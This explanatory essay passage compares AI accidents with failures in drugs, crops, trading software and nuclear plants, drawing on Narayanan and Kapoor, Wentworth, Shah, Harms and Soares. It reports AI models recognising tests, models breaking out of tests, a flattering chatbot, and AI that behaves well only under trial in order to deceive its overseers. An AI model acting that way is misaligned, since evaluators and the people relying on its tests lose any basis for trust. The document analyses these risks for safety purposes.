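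Competition could undermine their proposals too, since an agent with more access is more useful. They reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, citing driverless cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, because the social harms of a feed are much harder to trace to their source than a car crash is.

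### Recognizing a test

Testers assume that a system will behave in use much as it did in the test. Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently in the test without understanding anything, but this behavior took generations to evolve and worked only in one test environment. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about how people test software, so it may recognize a kind of test it has never encountered. Reports published by AI developers and government testers in 2026 describe models whose written reasoning often discusses whether they are in a test.

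If Thompson's circuit had been able to recognize his workbench, it could have worked perfectly there and failed after installation. In the telephone equipment he imagined, customers would have discovered the fault instead of engineers, but the damage would still have been a garbled message. Testing doesn't protect against such failures when a system can recognize the test, but how much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do.

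Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. People can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place defenses outside the system. They also expect companies to trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before it ran a factory.

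This is a good argument about systems that fail through incompetence. It is weaker for a system that can tell a trial from real use, because such a system could pass every early stage by behaving well only when it recognizes a trial.

### Many copies of one system

Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use a different program, and each program has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. About 100 hospitals will have a failure each year, and seldom more than 130. If all of them use the same program and one trigger affects every copy, the average is still 100 failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no hospital has a failure, and in the other year all 10,000 fail together, with no working hospital nearby to take their patients.

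Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data. They regard such concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and recommend decentralization. Having several suppliers helps only if their products fail for different reasons, but in 2026 models from three developers broke out of tests built by the same contractor.

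Other technologies have also had the same weakness in every copy. In 1970 most US corn shared the trait that made it vulnerable to blight, and every thalidomide tablet contained the same drug. But one correction can also repair every identical copy. When OpenAI's chatbot became too flattering, the company restored the previous version for everyone in about a day, whereas farmers had to wait until the next planting season to replace their corn.

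Thompson's circuit was hard to copy because the same settings worked less well even in another corner of the same chip. If a million telephones had contained perfect copies, a hot afternoon could have disrupted calls across a whole region. That would have been a serious nuisance, and worse for anyone who needed to call an ambulance.

### Speed

A model that makes mistakes as often as a person but works faster will make more of them in the same time, as Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, point out. The number of errors before anyone intervenes is roughly

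errors = decisions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone stops the system

A clerk who decides ten cases an hour and gets 1% wrong makes about one mistake in an eight-hour day. A program that decides 10,000 cases an hour with the same error rate makes 800 in that time. To limit the program to one mistake, its supervisors would have to notice the problem within about 36 seconds. Knight Capital's faulty software made about 1,500 trades a second, so noticing the fault after 36 seconds would have been far too late.

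The tone detector answered within 200 nanoseconds, but this speed did not make it dangerous because its errors did not accumulate. Things not made by search can also be fast, such as Knight's code, which people wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor add that few tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers give the fast part to a narrow automatic tool and keep people in charge of the whole system. Automatic safeguards, such as market circuit breakers, can also be fast.

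### Whether people can see a failure and undo it

Engineering becomes safe largely because people build something, see what goes wrong and try again. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* concludes from this that the danger lies wherever that cycle breaks down. If people can see the faults in AI systems and keep working on them, they will probably survive, so anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should study the cases in which people can't do this.

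Two of these cases, a sudden leap in ability and a system that behaves well in order to deceive, are well known, but Wentworth concentrates on less exotic ones. Some involve hidden faults or slow harms, as the examples of leaded petrol and the software executive show. In others, people may not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone, which looks like a ritual. An adviser could warn that the powder will explode, but the lord lacks the chemistry to check this, and the obvious experiment, mixing the powder in his own yard, is dangerous. If a second adviser says the ritual lets people see distant places, the lord cannot easily tell which adviser is right.

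Trial and error also needs a result that people can measure. A campaign can find out which speech wins a voter over. It can't find out in the same way which conversation would help the voter choose well, a contrast that Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.)

Wentworth considers the objection that companies have always rewarded employees for hiding problems, yet humanity is still here. Wentworth answers that wiping out humanity was hard with only 20th-century human abilities. This concedes that hidden faults are not new, so the difference would lie in the power of the systems that contain them.

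Rohin Shah, who leads work on advanced AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, expects trial and error to keep working. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, Shah's main reason is that developers will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build a system that works against its makers.

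The estimate depends heavily on AI progressing gradually, which Shah thinks is much more likely than a sudden leap. Shah calls this the biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. If AI did leap ahead suddenly, Shah puts the chance of disaster at 70%, with much less confidence. Both figures can hold only if the chance of a sudden leap is at most about 14%. Both are also estimates of extinction risk, so they are little help in judging the risk of smaller accidents.

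Shah thinks people probably also disagree about whether developers will fix the underlying problems or patch only what they see. One reader of the newsletter replied that machine-learning researchers tend to try random fixes until something seems to work. Experience with simpler searches supports both sides. Krcah's new score for jumping creatures led to another exploit, whereas Ofria found a lasting solution after two failures. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah still expected to see problems coming, but accepted some risk that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to systems able to seize power. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

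Max Harms tried to put numbers on the dispute in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms imagines a developer with a roughly human-level AI under tight control, a large staff of skeptical specialists and no commercial pressure. The developer wants to improve it step by step until it reliably accepts correction. Harms guesses that a leap in ability would ruin this project 25% of the time, deception 50% and confusion about the goal 70%. If the three are independent, the chance of success is

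0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%

The result depends heavily on whether the dangers are independent. The chance could be as high as 30% if they tended to affect the same projects, or zero if they affected different ones. Harms admits that the inputs are guesses, so the calculation mainly shows how several moderate dangers add up to a large one.

Wentworth replied in the comments that training on behavior selects for systems that look correctable and puts no direct pressure on how they think. Harms had asked why other fields with similar problems still make progress, and Wentworth answered that the market often saves them, provided enough customers can recognize a bad product. That answer fits two earlier cases. Programmers could time Sakana's kernels and soon exposed the false claims, but the users who tried OpenAI's flattering chatbot before its release liked it.

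The tone detector's errors showed up on an oscilloscope, and reloading its settings took moments. A version that silently altered bank records could have done damage for years, especially if the bank's backups copied the errors.

### The first attempt that matters

Nate Soares makes a narrower argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) about an AI system that becomes able to develop new technology by itself and could use it to overpower everyone else. Developers can test weaker systems and simulate the opportunity to take over, but they can't test the system with a real opportunity because they might not survive a failure. Some part of their theory about how the system thinks must therefore be right on the first high-stakes attempt.

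Soares compares this to making a man called Bob the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. Bob's neighbors can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behavior reveals little about what he would do with an army. A theory can also succeed for a long time and then fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted nearly everything people could measure, but anyone who used it to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at near light speed would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

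Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, disputed the comparison in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a response to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that in practice there will be many Bobs, and that each generation will do longer tasks with less supervision, as if one Bob ran a town and a later one a province. He thinks it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects failures to grow in size, so if people end in disaster, they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

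Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress does not close the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that kills the observers. Another commenter agreed that the gap exists but doubted that it matters so much, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Small steps don't guarantee a warning. In the Rennes drug trial, lower doses caused no serious trouble before the next dose killed a man. But only six people received that dose, and the rest of the world learned from the result. Soares's argument applies only where no such partial exposure is possible, which requires a system powerful enough to defeat all opposition. No system described so far comes close to this, though that doesn't show that none will.

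Space probes are a milder example of having only one attempt. Thompson's circuit would have been a poor choice for a probe, since it might not have been exposed to extreme cold until after launch. NASA's evolved antenna worked on its first mission because engineers understood the physics and had measured prototypes. Soares complains that AI developers have no comparable understanding of the systems they train.

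### Approval before use

Drugs differ from most products of search in that an outside body must approve them before companies can sell them.

| Technology | Who usually approves it before use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A national regulator | Trials in people, usually in three phases |
| Conventionally bred crops | Nobody, as far as safety is concerned | Field trials of yield and quality |
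| Trading strategies | The firm itself, within rules on order limits | The firm's own backtests |
| Driverless cars | State or local authorities in some places | Test driving and crash reports |
| Chatbots | In most countries, the developer | The developer's own tests and small user trials |

A developer's tests can mislead even when the developer is not hiding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in the validation data relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

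"AI as Normal Technology" argues that rules already slow the use of AI where mistakes are costly, citing the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's requirements for high-risk AI. The EU has since postponed those requirements until at least December 2027. Safety also slows development. A game-playing program can improve by playing against itself for a few hours, whereas driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of real driving had to be safe enough to allow the next.

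Soares doubts that regulatory approval would work for advanced AI, because regulators would face many teams offering different reassurances and would have no mature science for telling real solutions from false ones. Soares would license only a team that understood its system in detail. Drug regulators don't require this, and they approved modafinil although nobody knew how it worked. They can rely on trials because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested and act differently.

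Trials would work quite well for studying ordinary harms from chatbots. By the rule of three, a company would need to observe about 300,000 users with no cases of a particular serious harm to be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one user in 100,000. That is 0.06% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025. A drug company would have to spend more than a chatbot company to recruit that many people. The main difficulty would be recognizing the harm, as it was with the heart drugs in CAST.

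Regulatory approval also didn't stop doctors from giving the drugs tested in CAST to patients with much milder cases than the drugs were approved for. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a heart drug, and its users keep finding new ones. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to focus on particular uses of AI instead of on the models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this position further. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will set the pace of change. They criticize both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. In response to the objection that clinical trials will delay AI's medical benefits, they ask whether drug testing could become faster. They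 also favor many defenses against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

Slow institutions protect people only from uses that need their approval. A hospital may take years to adopt a diagnostic system, but OpenAI took two days to deliver its flattering update to ChatGPT's users. Requiring approval would have made little difference to Thompson's circuit in the laboratory, but a telephone company that tested the circuit across a normal year's temperatures would have rejected it.

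### Accidents that need no search

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents that does not involve search. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he concluded that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents if they run for long enough, and he called these "normal accidents". They happen when several small failures, each harmless alone, combine in a way the operators cannot understand at the time.

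Complex interactions and tight coupling make a system prone to accidents. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and operators get indirect or ambiguous information. Tight coupling means that parts depend closely on one another, so a failure in one quickly spreads. Railways are tightly coupled, but their parts interact in a simple sequence. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over if a professor falls ill. Nuclear plants have both properties. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further.

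Bianchi and colleagues apply the theory to AI. They rate the systems of 2023 as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products passed one model's output directly to another, and expect future systems to be both, like nuclear plants. Beyond complexity and coupling, they add that AI is easy to obtain, unlike a reactor, so failures can start anywhere. They also call AI incomplete, meaning that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fails on unfamiliar inputs. For a car controlled through a language model, they suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. The agents that companies now connect to databases and forums are much more tightly coupled than the systems Bianchi and colleagues described.

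The theory explains Knight Capital's losses better than the search hypothesis does, since programmers had designed every part of the system. The old function, the missing file and the unread warning were each minor problems, but because the system was connected to the market, together they caused a disaster within minutes.

Search can still add to accident potential by making interactions harder to follow. Older translation programs worked in stages, and engineers could check the output of each one. A single trained network now does the whole job, without those checkpoints. Thompson's circuit was an extreme case of complex interaction, since cells with no connection to the output affected the result. Perrow's theory correctly predicts that such a circuit could fail in baffling ways. But it would have endangered people only if someone had also coupled it tightly to something that mattered.

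A weakness of the theory is that "for long enough" could mean almost any length of time. Its main rival, high reliability theory, concerns organizations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents, through constant training, backup equipment and a culture in which staff watch for trouble. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories. On their account, good habits prevent accidents, but a long safe record makes people complacent, and their practice slowly drifts from the written procedures. They can then no longer coordinate closely when an emergency requires it. Shrivastava and colleagues also observe that an inevitable accident does not matter in practice if it will probably happen long after the system has been retired.

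A low accident rate is less reassuring for software with many copies. A plant that averages one accident every 10,000 years will probably have none in 40 years of operation. A million copies of a program with the same accident rate would together have about 100 a year.
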